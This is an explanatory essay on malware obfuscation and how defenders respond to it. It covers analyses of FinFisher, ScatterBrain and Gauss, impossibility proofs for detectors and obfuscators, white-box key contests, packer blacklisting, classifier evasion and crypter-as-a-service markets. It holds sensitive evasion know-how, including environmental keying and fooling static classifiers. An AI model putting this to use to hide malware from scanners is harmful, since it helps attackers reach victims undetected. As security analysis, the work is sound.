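Filip Kafka, who led ESET's analysis, expected FinFisher's makers to respond with protection that would cost them more but be easier to crack. The next major public analysis doesn't support the prediction that it would be easier to crack. Kaspersky's *FinFisher spyware improves its arsenal with four levels of obfuscation* (2021) reports that the research took eight months, and Dark Reading's *Notorious Spyware Tool Found Hiding Beneath Four Layers of Obfuscation* describes this as full-time work. But the research also covered versions for three operating systems and a component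 that infects a computer's start-up firmware, and nobody has published how long the obfuscation alone took to analyse.

Earlier tools translated the private instructions, cleaned up the result, converted it to ordinary machine code and loaded it into a disassembler. *Deobfuscating virtualized malware using Hex Rays Decompiler* (2023) shows how to do the whole job inside IDA and its decompiler, so analysts no longer have to build a separate tool.

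### ScatterBrain, and one tool for many samples

FinFisher's protection belonged to a single product, while ScatterBrain is a private protector that Chinese espionage groups use for POISONPLUG.SHADOW, a backdoor that gives them lasting access to a victim's machine. According to Gurucul's *Scatterbrain* (2025), Google's threat analysts had followed the groups' campaigns against targets in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region since 2022 and linked the backdoor mainly to a group called APT41.

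ScatterBrain is a compiler that obfuscates a program while building it. GBHackers, a security news site, reports that the compiler scrambles the control flow, changes individual instructions and hides every link to system functions. In January 2025, Google published an analysis and a deobfuscator that works without running the malware. The deobfuscator recovers the control flow, restores the links and writes out a new, working program. Google had started its tracking almost three years earlier, but analysts would not have spent all that time on the obfuscation.

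This much work can be worthwhile because a protector applies the same methods to every program. Once analysts can undo those methods, they can often read every sample that uses the protector, just as a detector for the Mutation Engine caught every virus built with it. Salwan and colleagues tested 46 settings, and the code they recovered for a given hash function was the same size under all of them. Analysts therefore have a strong reason to build a tool for a product like Themida, which has many customers, whereas a tool for a private protector covers only the programs of the groups that share it.

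A protector's makers can also change its methods. The accounting firm PwC had already analysed ScatterBrain's predecessor, ScatterBee, but the newer version was different enough that Google's analysts had to build their own deobfuscator.

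## Can code be made impossible to read?

Analysts eventually read FinFisher and ScatterBrain, but only after writing new tools for each. Theorists have proved that no tool can judge every program correctly, and that no protector can make every program unreadable. The proofs still allow tools and protectors that work on many programs, and one piece of malware has apparently kept part of its code secret since 2012.

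### Detectors that are always right

Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a file. If some programs do it and others don't, no procedure can answer correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains a certain 16 bytes, which a scanner can always answer.

The proof relies on the halting problem. If someone adds an instruction that deletes a file to the end of a program that only calculates, the new program deletes the file only if the calculation finishes. A perfect test for deletion would therefore reveal whether any given calculation finishes, and Turing proved that no test can do this for every calculation.

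Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gave a more direct argument for viruses. Suppose someone has a detector that is always right. An author can then write a program that contains the detector and works as follows:

1. The program runs the detector on itself.
2. If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing.
3. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects another program.

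A program can be written to run a virus detector on itself and infect other programs only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus". Any answer the detector gives about this program is wrong, so it can avoid an error only by never answering.

Tapiador's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) points out that this argument assumes a detector that doesn't run the program. For detectors that monitor behaviour, Cohen argued that a virus may act only on certain inputs, so the detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which leads back to the original problem. Cohen also showed that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Both versions can run the procedure on the pair, then behave differently if it reports that they are equivalent and identically if it reports that they aren't.

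Cohen's proof shows only that each detector fails on some virus, perhaps a different one for each detector, so a scanner maker could add a special rule for his program. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, described a single virus on which every detector fails. Each copy runs a subroutine on itself and spreads only if the subroutine doesn't return "yes". When it spreads, it replaces the subroutine in the new copy with a random program, which could be any detector. Every detector is therefore wrong about some possible copy that contains it, because that copy spreads only if the detector doesn't flag it.

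Chess and White's result rules out an error-free detector even for a virus that analysts fully understand. But part of the virus stays the same in every copy, so a scanner could catch them all by looking for that part, though it would also flag similar programs that never spread. Chess and White thought no user would object to these false alarms, and they expected their result to have little practical effect.

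Royal and colleagues, who built PolyUnpack, proved in 2006 that no procedure can always recognise unpacking either. Bueno, Compton and colleagues give a version of the proof in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*. They take a simulator that runs other programs step by step and never executes its own data, then change it to jump into its data when the simulated program finishes. The changed simulator shows unpacking behaviour only if the simulated program finishes, so a perfect test for unpacking would again solve the halting problem.

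### Limits on memory and time

These proofs allow programs unlimited memory and time, which Bueno and colleagues consider unrealistic. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so a program that runs for more steps than there are states must repeat one. Without new input, it will then loop forever. A tool can watch the program for that many steps, and if it hasn't unpacked by then, it never will. The problem is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives the right answer. But this procedure is useless in practice, because one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

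A time limit makes the problem easier. Bueno and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a program unpack within a given number of steps, such as a million. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Their proof uses a program that reads values for a 3-SAT problem, the kind used to build opaque constants, and unpacks only if the values solve it.

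Spinellis had proved a similar result in 2003 for recognising known viruses of limited length. He described a virus that carries a logical formula. Each generation tries the next combination of true and false, and passes on whether any combination has worked so far. With the formula "(A or B) and not A", this happens:

```
generation   A       B       formula   any success so far?
1            false   false   false     no
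2            true    false   false     no
3            false   true    true      yes
4            true    true    false     yes
```

Suppose a detector has to decide whether a program that looks like the fourth generation, with "yes" in the last column, descends from the original virus. It does only if some combination makes the formula true, so a fast and reliable detector could quickly tell whether any such formula can be true. The number of combinations grows from four with two variables to about 1.3 × 10³⁰ with 100.

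Spinellis also pointed out that a scanner could easily avoid the problem by flagging every program of this general form, whatever the last column contains. This would be fast, and the false alarms would be on programs that hardly anyone has.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many others may be manageable. Bueno and colleagues give the example of hardware verification, in which engineers check whether a chip design can reach a forbidden state. In the early 1980s, verification tools could handle designs with about 16 one-bit memory cells. Three decades later they could handle around 5,000, even though the problem is NP-complete.

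### What the proofs leave open

The undecidability proofs rule out a detector that gives a correct answer for every program, but not one that is right in most cases or sometimes answers "unknown". Scanners with generic decryption already do something similar when they stop emulating a program before reaching a verdict.

The proofs also don't prevent analysts from settling the question for a given program, if they're willing to work on it for months. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, but that no scheme can detect every virus. His example virus put the line "1234567" at the start of each infected file, so a user could refuse to run files that began with it. The virus's author could then get past this check by changing the line to "123456".

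These theorems apply equally to undisguised programs, so they don't provide a way to make code unreadable. For that, a malware author needs problems that are reliably hard to solve but easy to produce, which cryptography provides. *Using Mobile Agent Results to Create Hard-To-Detect Computer Viruses* (Wang, 2012) describes a theoretical virus whose changing signatures are hard to work out unless a cryptographic assumption fails.

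### Obfuscators that hide everything

In 2001 Barak and colleagues defined an ideal called virtual black-box obfuscation, in which someone with the obfuscated program can learn nothing more from it than they could by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. They also proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

Their proof uses two small programs that share two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*:

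- Program C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on *a* for a limited time. It returns 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only send inputs to C and D will almost certainly get nothing but zeros. If *a* has 128 random bits, each guess has one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right. But someone who has the code of C can give it to D, which returns 1, showing that C doesn't always return 0. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled C, because the scrambled version must still return *b* for *a*. Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one that no obfuscator can fully protect.

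The theorem doesn't rule out hiding particular programs. For example, a login program can store a hash of the password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. Someone who reads the whole program still has to guess the password.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, such as one that calculates x + y and one that calculates (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y). If one of them is obfuscated, a reader should not be able to work out which one it was with any feasible amount of computing.

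An obfuscator with unlimited time could turn two circuits of the same size that compute the same function into one identical circuit, as *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains. It could put all circuits of that size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the function, but doing this efficiently is difficult.

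Even efficient indistinguishability obfuscation would hide less than a malware author might hope. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum that it is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation, whose output reveals no more than any other program of the same size and function would. If every such program reveals a secret, the obfuscated one does too. Obfuscation also can't hide what a program does to the machine. Ransomware would still have to call Windows functions to open and overwrite files, and a sandbox would record those calls.

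Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. Efficiency was a separate problem. In one early line of constructions, doubling the size of a formula made its obfuscated version about 1,900 times larger, which later work reduced to 32 times. Newer methods can bring the growth close to proportional in some cases, but *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still says that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical". The paper attributes much of the overhead to repeating a computationally heavy encryption step for each bit of the program's input, and proposes replacing that step with matrix multiplication.

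Suegami works on this at PSE, a research group in the Ethereum Foundation. According to PSE's *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap was 10% complete in early 2026. By the end of September, PSE planned to demonstrate practical obfuscation for programs with about 64 bits of input (eight characters of plain English text), or at least estimate the hardware required.

In October 2025 another team reported obfuscating C-17, a standard test circuit, with very little overhead. But C-17 has only six logic gates and five one-bit inputs, so a table of its outputs for all 32 input combinations would hide the design just as well.

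### Hiding a key in published code

Some malware authors only need to hide one number, such as a decryption key. Payment apps and video services also have to hide keys, because their programs run on customers' devices. White-box cryptography is an attempt to build a key into a program so that people who have all the code can run it but can't extract the key.

The WhibOx contests test how well source code can hide a cryptographic key. Designers submit code containing a key, the organisers publish it, and attackers try to recover the key. The entries in 2017 and 2019 used the encryption standard AES, and those in 2021 and 2024 used ECDSA, a method for digital signatures.

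| Contest | Entries | Unbroken at the end | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
| 2021 | 97 | 0 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 47 | 0 | almost 5 days |

Only 13 of the entries in the 2017 contest lasted more than a day. Three entries survived the 2019 contest, but attackers broke them afterward. According to the results on WhibOx (2024), a team mostly from Germany's federal office for information security broke 46 of the 47 entries, and the rules barred teams from attacking their own.

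Attackers can often extract a key without understanding the code. In 2016 Bos and colleagues adapted a technique for extracting keys from devices by measuring their power consumption. The attacker runs the program on many inputs, records the values it handles, and looks for statistical links between them and a guess at one byte of the key. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so testing the bytes separately takes at most 4,096 guesses instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. The attack broke most existing designs automatically.

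The contests may not include the best designs, because a company has little reason to publish its strongest protection for a share of $2,000, the total prize money in 2024. The small prizes also gave attackers little reason to spend months on an entry. The results suggest that hiding a key in code can delay a skilled attacker for days or weeks, but they offer no evidence that the key would stay hidden for years.

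### Leaving the key out

Attackers can extract a hidden key because the program contains it. In 1998 Riordan and Schneier proposed leaving the key out and having the program calculate it from its surroundings, an approach called environmental keying. Only a machine with the right surroundings can decrypt the code.

Sharif and colleagues showed in 2008 how to apply this automatically to the conditions that trigger malware. Suppose a program waits for a certain command from its operator. Normally it compares each incoming message with a stored word, so an analyst can read both the word and the code it triggers. Their method stores only a hash of the word and encrypts the triggered code under a key derived from the word. The program still recognises the right command, but the analyst sees a hash and encrypted bytes. The method needs an exact match, so it doesn't work for a condition such as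 "any date after 6 March", which many values satisfy.

Quarkslab's *Bradley hash and decrypt Gauss* describes Bradley, an earlier virus design by Filiol with three encrypted layers. The outermost layer defended against antivirus software and calculated the key to the second, which handled infection and calculated the key to the third, the payload. Gauss, a real piece of malware, used a simpler scheme that seemed to decrypt all its hidden parts together.

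### The Gauss payload

Kaspersky discovered Gauss in 2012 while looking for programs similar to Flame, another espionage tool. Kaspersky recorded more than 2,500 infections from late May that year, most of them in the Middle East. Gauss stole data, and its USB module carried an encrypted payload that Kaspersky couldn't open. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how the module looked for its target:

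1. It listed the folders on Windows' search path. To these it added the names in the Program Files folder that began with a character after "z", such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
2. It joined the names in pairs, added a fixed value to each pair, and applied the hash function MD5 about 10,000 times in a row.
3. It compared the result with a stored hash. If a pair matched, the module calculated the decryption key from the same pair with a different fixed value. If none matched, it stopped.

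Analysts could read all these steps. They had the fixed values and the hash but lacked only the two names. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations, then published the details in August 2012 and asked cryptographers for help. Softpedia's *Hashcat Releases Tool for Cracking Encrypted Payload of the Gauss Malware* reports that Jens Steube, who created the password-cracking program Hashcat, released a tool for attacking the hash. Nobody appears to have announced a successful decryption since.

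Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) gives the length of the key as 128 bits, far too long for anyone to try every key. But an analyst can guess the names instead, so the key is only as strong as the names are hard to guess. Suppose a computer calculates 100 billion MD5 hashes a second, roughly what a fast graphics card can do today. At 10,000 hashes per guess, it can test 10 million guesses a second:

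| What the analyst has to guess | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| A day of the year | 366 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| Two names, each on a list of a million | 10¹² | 28 hours |
| One name on a list of a million, and any eight Arabic letters | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1,200 years |
| One name on a list of a million, and any twelve Arabic letters | 2.3 × 10²³ | 740 million years |
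| A random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁴ years |

A thousand such cards would finish the eight-letter search in about 14 months, but the twelve-letter search would still be hopeless. Malware that takes its key from a date, or from a program on a public list, has few possible keys, so it is easy to open once an analyst understands the scheme. Repeating the hash makes each guess take 10,000 times as much computation but barely slows the victim's machine, since a machine with 60 names on its list has only 3,600 pairs to check, which takes seconds.

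A scanner can still recognise Gauss's payload by its encrypted bytes. Analysts learned from the loader that the attackers were targeting machines with one particular program installed. Someone who still has such a machine, or who guesses the names the key is derived from, could decrypt the payload today.

An attacker can also keep part of the malware on a server and send it only to selected victims. An analyst with only the downloader has no encrypted file to open and no stored hash to check guesses against, so faster computers don't help. But once the server sends the missing part to a victim, anyone monitoring the victim's machine can copy it.

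## How do defenders judge code they have not read?

A scanner can block the Gauss payload without anyone having read it, because analysts already have a copy. Usually, though, a scanner has to allow or block a file immediately, and no analyst has seen that file before. Defenders then rely on evidence from outside the hidden code: which packer the author used, who signed the file, how many other machines have it, and what it does once it runs.

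### Blocking the packer

In the mid-2000s some antivirus companies began to treat certain packers as suspicious in themselves. Szappanos (2007) explains in *Exepacker blacklisting* how the Hungarian company VirusBuster came to do this in December 2006. Its support staff already looked first for packed files in the Windows folders when a customer brought in a machine that might be infected, and these files were almost always malware.

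Blocking every packed file would have caused too many false alarms. The company Bit9 had found that roughly 5,100 of about 2.9 million clean files were packed, fewer than two in a thousand. But clean files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose someone adds 1,000 malicious files to Bit9's collection, 92% of them packed, the same share as in a standard list of malware then in circulation. The rule would catch 920 malicious files and wrongly block 5,100 clean ones.

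VirusBuster therefore decided packer by packer, with advice from specialists at other antivirus companies. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Packers that only malware authors had.** If a new packer turned up in malware and none of the specialists could find it on a website or forum, they concluded that it had no public release. VirusBuster always blocked these and never had a false alarm from them.
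- **Packers common in legitimate software**, such as UPX, Themida, ASProtect and Armadillo. VirusBuster let these through.
- **Public packers that appeared mostly in malware**, such as UPack and NsPack. Here the company had to weigh the malware it would catch against the legitimate programs it would block. UPack appeared in six of Bit9's clean files and in 103 of VirusBuster's new malware samples.

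In the first quarter of 2007, these rules flagged 20,000 incoming samples, most of which VirusBuster would otherwise have missed. Fewer than a dozen users complained about false alarms, but complaints are a weak measure of how many occurred, since a user whose program disappears may believe the scanner and not complain.

The exemption for legitimate software was the weak point because it covered the strongest protectors. "We can't blacklist them and we are not able to unpack them," Szappanos wrote. The Bagle worm's creators had switched to ASProtect in March 2006 and repacked their program about every five minutes. Attackers can still use such protectors. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, lists Themida and VMProtect among the tools of the North Korean group APT38.

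### What classifiers learn from packed files

Later products replaced some handwritten rules with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell malware from harmless software. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a classifier that never runs the file learns to recognise malware or only packing.

They collected 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 harmless and unpacked, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 33,681 packed malware samples. They then ran them all through nine existing packers and one of their own, which produced 341,444 more files. From each file they extracted 56,543 features, such as header fields, the names of system functions listed in the file, readable text and short sequences of bytes. The results below are for a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many small decision trees.

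| Training files | Test files | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked harmless programs, packed malware | Packed harmless programs | 23.4% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless programs from some packers, malware from the others | The same packers with the roles swapped | 87% to 99.99% misjudged |
| Both kinds, all from one packer | More files from that packer | 4–10% wrongly flagged, 3–9% missed |
| Both kinds, from eight packers | Files from the ninth packer | 5–83% wrongly flagged, 2–5% missed |
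| Both kinds, from all nine packers | Packed files from the field | 7% wrongly flagged, 42% missed |

The classifier did well when the same packer had been used on harmless and malicious files, so packing had not hidden everything. UPX, for example, leaves visible one system function from each library the program uses, and most packers leave parts of the embedded resources readable.

But these traces may have nothing to do with harm. When the researchers held back one packer for testing, the most useful features usually came from the headers of CAB archives, a Windows format for compressed files. In the original collection, 6,717 harmless programs contained these headers, compared with 1,269 malicious ones. The classifier therefore treated them as a sign that a program was safe, which an attacker can easily imitate. By adding byte sequences typical of harmless programs, the researchers got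 2,483 of 2,494 previously detected malware samples past a classifier they had carefully trained on both harmless and malicious packed files.

The researchers' own packer encrypted the whole program. The classifier still judged 73% of the packed files correctly, mainly because the malware in the collection tended to be smaller than the benign programs. Once the researchers removed file size and entropy and chose the other features from a balanced set, the classifier did no better than chance.

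In February 2019, researchers tested six commercial products on VirusTotal that relied on machine learning and static features. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files. The products wrongly flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. For every product and packer, the share of malicious files flagged was within two percentage points of the share of harmless ones. With Themida, one product flagged 79.2% of the harmless files and 78.4% of the malicious ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart.

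Szappanos had objected to this kind of test years earlier, because anyone can produce thousands of false alarms by packing innocent files that no user would ever encounter. The objection applies to the error rates of the six products, which may be much lower on the packed software people install, but not to the 23.4% in the table, because those harmless programs were already packed when the researchers collected them.

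### How quickly scanners learn a new packer

For *Getting Ahead of the Arms Race* (2021), Menéndez and colleagues spent six months changing a packer and submitting malware packed with it to VirusTotal, which ran 56 antivirus engines at the time. For the typical sample, 81% of the engines flagged it before packing, 52% after packing with ordinary UPX, and 12% after packing with an early modified version.

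When the researchers rechecked files from a later version three days after submitting them, the typical detection rate had risen from 27% to 33%. Three engines accounted for the whole increase. But some engines had also begun to flag harmless programs packed with ordinary UPX, which the researchers discovered when the antivirus software on one of their own computers did so. Some of these false alarms disappeared within two days.

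The final version used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly kept and varied the packed files that the fewest engines detected. This brought the typical detection rate down to 19.6%, but the random files the search started with were already at 21.8%, so evolution added little. Only four of the 56 engines still resisted the packer well.

The engines were mostly detecting the packer. When the researchers blanked out its loader in 1,000 of the most easily detected files, the typical detection rate fell from 57% to about 21%. VirusTotal's engines also lack some evidence a product can collect on a user's machine, so these rates don't show how many of the files would have infected someone.

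### Marking packed files with a licence

Commercial packers have both honest and criminal users, a problem that neither blocking nor classifying had solved. In *IEEE Software Taggant System*, Kennedy and Muttik proposed a way to tell them apart. A packer would add a cryptographic mark to every file to show which licence had produced it, much as explosives manufacturers add chemical markers called taggants so that investigators can trace their products.

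If malware carried the mark of a particular packer licence, antivirus companies would add that licence to a shared blocklist, and its owner would have to buy another. Packer makers would add their free trial versions to the list before releasing them. The standards body IEEE ran the project and, according to Virus Bulletin's *IEEE announces Anti-Malware Support Service* (2014), offered it as part of a service for the whole industry.

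Muttik's *Economic Sanctions on Malware* (2016) reported that more packer makers were joining, but called the number of marked files "a drop in the ocean". In October 2016, Kennedy's *IEEE Anti-Malware Support Service* presented the system as a way to reduce false alarms. A September 2017 press release, *TagVault.org publishes Software Identification SWID Tag Signing Guidelines*, still mentions a sister service for clean files, but not the taggants. The system seems to have faded away without an announcement.

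The marking scheme's reach was always limited, because malware authors who write their own packers have no licence to lose. Muttik also cites an economic analysis by Singh and Lakhotia, who pointed out that a packer maker might profit by secretly selling malware authors a version that left no mark. Timing was probably a problem too, since antivirus companies couldn't treat an unmarked file as suspicious until most legitimate packed software carried marks, and until then software makers gained little by adding them.

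### Knowing who made the program

Code signing identifies a program's maker, whether or not the program is packed. On Windows, a developer obtains a certificate from a company that vouches for the developer's identity, and signs each program with a secret key. (This digital signature is unrelated to the byte patterns, also called signatures, that scanners search for.) Windows can then check that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

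A valid signature doesn't show what a program does. But if one program from a developer turns out to be malicious, defenders can block everything signed with the same certificate, including files nobody has examined. Muttik considered this the most effective approach for security products because it requires little from defenders but is expensive for attackers. The cheapest certificate cost about $75 a year, and an attacker would probably lose it soon after signing malware with it.

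Attackers responded by stealing certificates, and some malware searches infected machines for them. The 15 certificates that Muttik's company, Intel Security, found most often on malware and unwanted software fell into two large groups. Some had leaked or been stolen, and others belonged to adware makers, who bought theirs because stealing certificates would have made them plainly criminal. Aghakhani and colleagues write that Stuxnet, Flame and LockerGoga got past defences with valid signatures.

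It is harder to say how common this is. Intel Security's graph of signed malware and unwanted software rises steadily, but it shows a running total, which can't fall, and it doesn't show what share of malware was signed. The graph is also about ten years old, so it can't show whether theft has become more or less common since.

App stores add a review and the power to remove a developer. In 2015, registration cost $99 for Apple's store and $25 for Google's, while many other Android stores charged nothing. Muttik rated the malware problem as negligible in Apple's store, low in Google's and serious in the others, and concluded that the cost of misbehaving seemed to have a direct influence. But the stores differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the fee. Apple also signs every app itself and can exclude one immediately, which probably matters more to a criminal than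 an extra $74. An app can also get through a review by behaving well during it and fetching its harmful part later.

### Reputation and allowlists

Security companies can also judge a file by how old and how common it is. The security software on a user's machine sends the file's hash to the company's server, which records how many customers have the file and when it first appeared. A file that a million machines have had for two years is unlikely to be new malware.

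Reputation systems turn server-side polymorphism against the attacker. Szappanos cites an ESET count of 38,261 variants of the Swizzor Trojan in one week of 2005. A scanner using signatures for individual files could not have kept up, but a reputation system would have classed nearly all of those variants as new and rare.

A legitimate program is also new and rare on the day of its release, and software that a company writes for its own staff stays rare. The IEEE's sister service tried to help by letting software makers submit details of their files before release. Kennedy and Muttik's *IEEE Clean File Metadata Exchange* explains that each security product had until then kept its own list of clean files, and that these lists varied in quality.

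With a strict allowlist, a machine runs only programs that someone has approved. This blocks unknown malware without anyone having to read it, but someone has to approve every new program and update. Attackers can also misuse the approved programs. PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, can download files and change settings, so an intruder may be able to do a lot of damage without installing an unfamiliar program.

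### Watching the victim's machine

Behavioural detection can catch the misuse of a trusted program. A security product on the user's machine records actions such as changing another program's memory or overwriting files, and intervenes when a combination looks malicious. Overwriting the user's documents reveals even ransomware that is signed and encrypted.

By then the program is already running. If the product acts only after 20 documents have been overwritten, the user has lost 20 documents unless there is a backup. Setting the limit at two would save most of them, but might also cause a false alarm by stopping a program that compresses photographs. The detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested missed most malware on users' machines when allowed few false alarms.

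### Why defenders skip the reading

These methods might have spread because reading failed, took too long, or wasn't needed for detection. VirusBuster's experience supports each explanation for a different kind of packer. Automatic reading had failed on ASProtect, and Szappanos had yet to see an antivirus engine that could unpack it. Reading was unnecessary when only malware authors had the packer, because recognizing the packer was enough for a correct verdict.

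Analysts could read code packed with many other packers, but not quickly enough. Adding an unpacker to the scanner usually took more work than blocking the packer, and malware authors then switched to a more complicated packer. Szappanos expected that by the time users received a signature for a program's 1,243rd variant, they would already have the 1,856th. In one large collection, VirusBuster needed about 140,000 signatures to detect 240,000 individual samples, but only 20 packer rules to detect another 60,000.

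Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Given-Wilson and colleagues (2021) write in *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* that running every file also takes too many resources for most detection engines, so the teams that study new malware do it instead. Speed and resource limits therefore explain more of the spread of these methods than any proof that the code was unreadable.

The savings apply only to detection. A packer rule can't identify the malware's family or extract its server address. If the program had already run, a customer would learn that it was packed with UPack, but not what it had stolen or which changes to undo.

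## What does hiding cost the author, and reading the analyst?

Someone usually has to read a program to find out what it stole, and that takes skilled work. Hiding the program also takes resources, which helps explain why most malware is less well protected than it could be. Only about 1% of the custom-packed samples that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied restored their code piece by piece, although packers that did this were on sale. Most of the evasive samples in Maffia and colleagues' study used a single technique.

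### What strong protection costs

Strong protection slows a program down. Suppose ransomware needs ten minutes to encrypt a victim's files. If virtualization slowed it as much as it slowed MD5 in the tests by Salwan and colleagues, encryption would take 100 minutes under one interpreter and 47 days under three. An author can avoid most of this by virtualizing only code that runs briefly, such as a check for a sandbox.

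Hiding the code also makes the program larger. Szappanos notes that malware authors care about size when their program has to copy itself from one PC to another. FSG's stub would add 158 bytes to a 20 KB worm, while ASProtect's would more than double the worm's size.

Complicated protection is more likely to break the program, as when Simile destroyed files by accident. A protector that relies on obscure features of Windows may fail on a version its maker never tested, and victims won't report the failure to the malware's author.

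Protection that gets a program past one tool may alert another. VirusBuster blocked programs just for using certain packers, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency, advises defenders to write detection rules for common packing tricks such as sandbox checks and junk code.

Authors also have to change their protection once analysts have learned how it works. According to Szappanos, Bagle's authors had the source code of a public packer called PeX and kept modifying it. Some scanners could still unpack the early versions, but eventually PeX had changed so much that it was effectively a new packer. This is harder for authors who use a commercial protector, because they don't have its source code.

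Weak protection is enough for many authors because it only has to outlast one campaign. An analyst interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues said that malware dies within hours "or at most days". The makers of FinFisher had more reason to pay for strong protection, since they sold the same spyware for years.

### Buying protection as a service

Most serious criminals pay someone else to disguise their malware because the work is complex and time-consuming, according to Krebs on Security's *Why Malware Crypting Services Deserve More Scrutiny* (2023). A packer made to evade antivirus products is called a crypter.

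Once an antivirus company recognises a crypter's stub, every program that uses it is exposed, as with Cascade's decryptor. This is why sellers offer crypters as a service with regular updates, as de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo (2024) explain in *Understanding Crypter-as-a-Service in a popular underground marketplace*. They collected 1,492 threads spanning 13 years from HackForums, an English-language forum. About a quarter came from people looking for help or a product.

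Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, studied 491 threads from exploit.in, a Russian-language forum that charges for access. The threads date from January 2020 to August 2025 and show a wide range of prices:

| Service | Advertised price or salary |
|---|---|
| One file packed by EasyCrypt, an automated service | $5 |
| Unlimited files from EasyCrypt | $109 a month |
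| A crypter that customers run themselves | $600 a month |
| Handmade stubs from one developer | $500–1,000 a week |
| A subscription to AsmCrypt | $3,000 a month |
| A stub that no other customer uses | $8,000–12,000 a month |
| A full-time developer | $5,000–15,000 a month |

EasyCrypt advertises that it refreshes its stub every four hours, or about 180 times a month, so a subscriber pays around 61 cents per refresh. A service can charge this little if many customers share the cost. But if they also share a stub, a scanner that can detect one customer's malware may detect everyone else's. An exclusive stub avoids this, but one customer has to pay for all the work. Criminals who advertised for a full-time developer complained that public services were too slow, too unstable or too widely shared.

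Prices also depend on which defences the stub has to evade. A stub that only has to evade a file scanner is simpler than one that must also evade tools that monitor memory and behaviour, so behavioural detection has probably raised authors' costs, even when no analyst reads their code.

It is hard to tell how long a packed file stays undetected. Sellers on exploit.in typically guaranteed three to seven days and offered to repack the file for free if a scanner detected it sooner. One promised that none of 26 scanners would detect a packed file for five to seven days. But a free repack costs an automated service almost nothing, so a seller could promise a week even if most files lasted only a day. Some sellers renewed their stubs every 24 to 48 hours, which suggests they expected detection sooner than the guarantees imply.

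The experiment by Menéndez and colleagues suggests the opposite, because detection of their packed files rose only slightly in three days. But nobody was using those files to attack people, so antivirus companies may have had less reason to hurry.

Forum prices are also only asking prices. Jeannot and colleagues couldn't verify sales or quality, and experienced forum members believed most sellers were scammers or did poor work. Some buyers therefore insist that the forum hold their payment until they receive a working file.

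Police cases give firmer evidence that people buy these services. In 2020 Romanian police arrested two people accused of running the crypters CyberSeal and Dataprotector. CyberScoop reports that the services cost between $40 and $300. INCIBE reports in *Two suspects arrested for managing malware encryption services* (2020) that they had been on sale since 2010 and more than 1,560 criminals had used them. The Australian Signals Directorate found automated packing from $25 per file in 2026, so prices at the low end have apparently not risen much.

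The Romanian suspects also offered to test malware against antivirus software for as little as $7. VirusTotal does this for free, but it shares its findings with defenders. Criminal testing services keep the results private, so a customer can repack a file until no scanner detects it and only then send it to victims. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the seizure of four domains and a server used to sell both packing and testing. Outsourcing makes hiding cheaper, but it also lets one police operation cut off many customers at once.

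### How long reading takes

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to repeat a recent job while sharing their screens. Five analysed malware, and the others mainly looked for security flaws. The original jobs had taken between several hours and several weeks.

Both groups worked in much the same way. They began with an overview, and 15 of the 16 listed the program's readable text and the system functions it called. They then skimmed the most promising functions for familiar patterns. When they had a specific guess, they tested it, usually by running the program. They read code line by line only when it was simple or when running it was difficult.

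One malware analyst noticed a function that had the addresses of several well-known websites next to calls that open network connections. The analyst concluded from these and the function's return value that the program was checking whether it had internet access. Packing hides such clues until the analyst unpacks the program, and they may stay hidden even then if the author has also encrypted the text.

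The participants chose programs they found interesting, so routine jobs may be quicker. *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured the time directly by giving 72 people the same two small programs. Each person had to find the input that would make each program print a success message. The programs totalled only 353 lines of source code and neither was obfuscated, but participants could use only a disassembler, with no decompiler or debugger.

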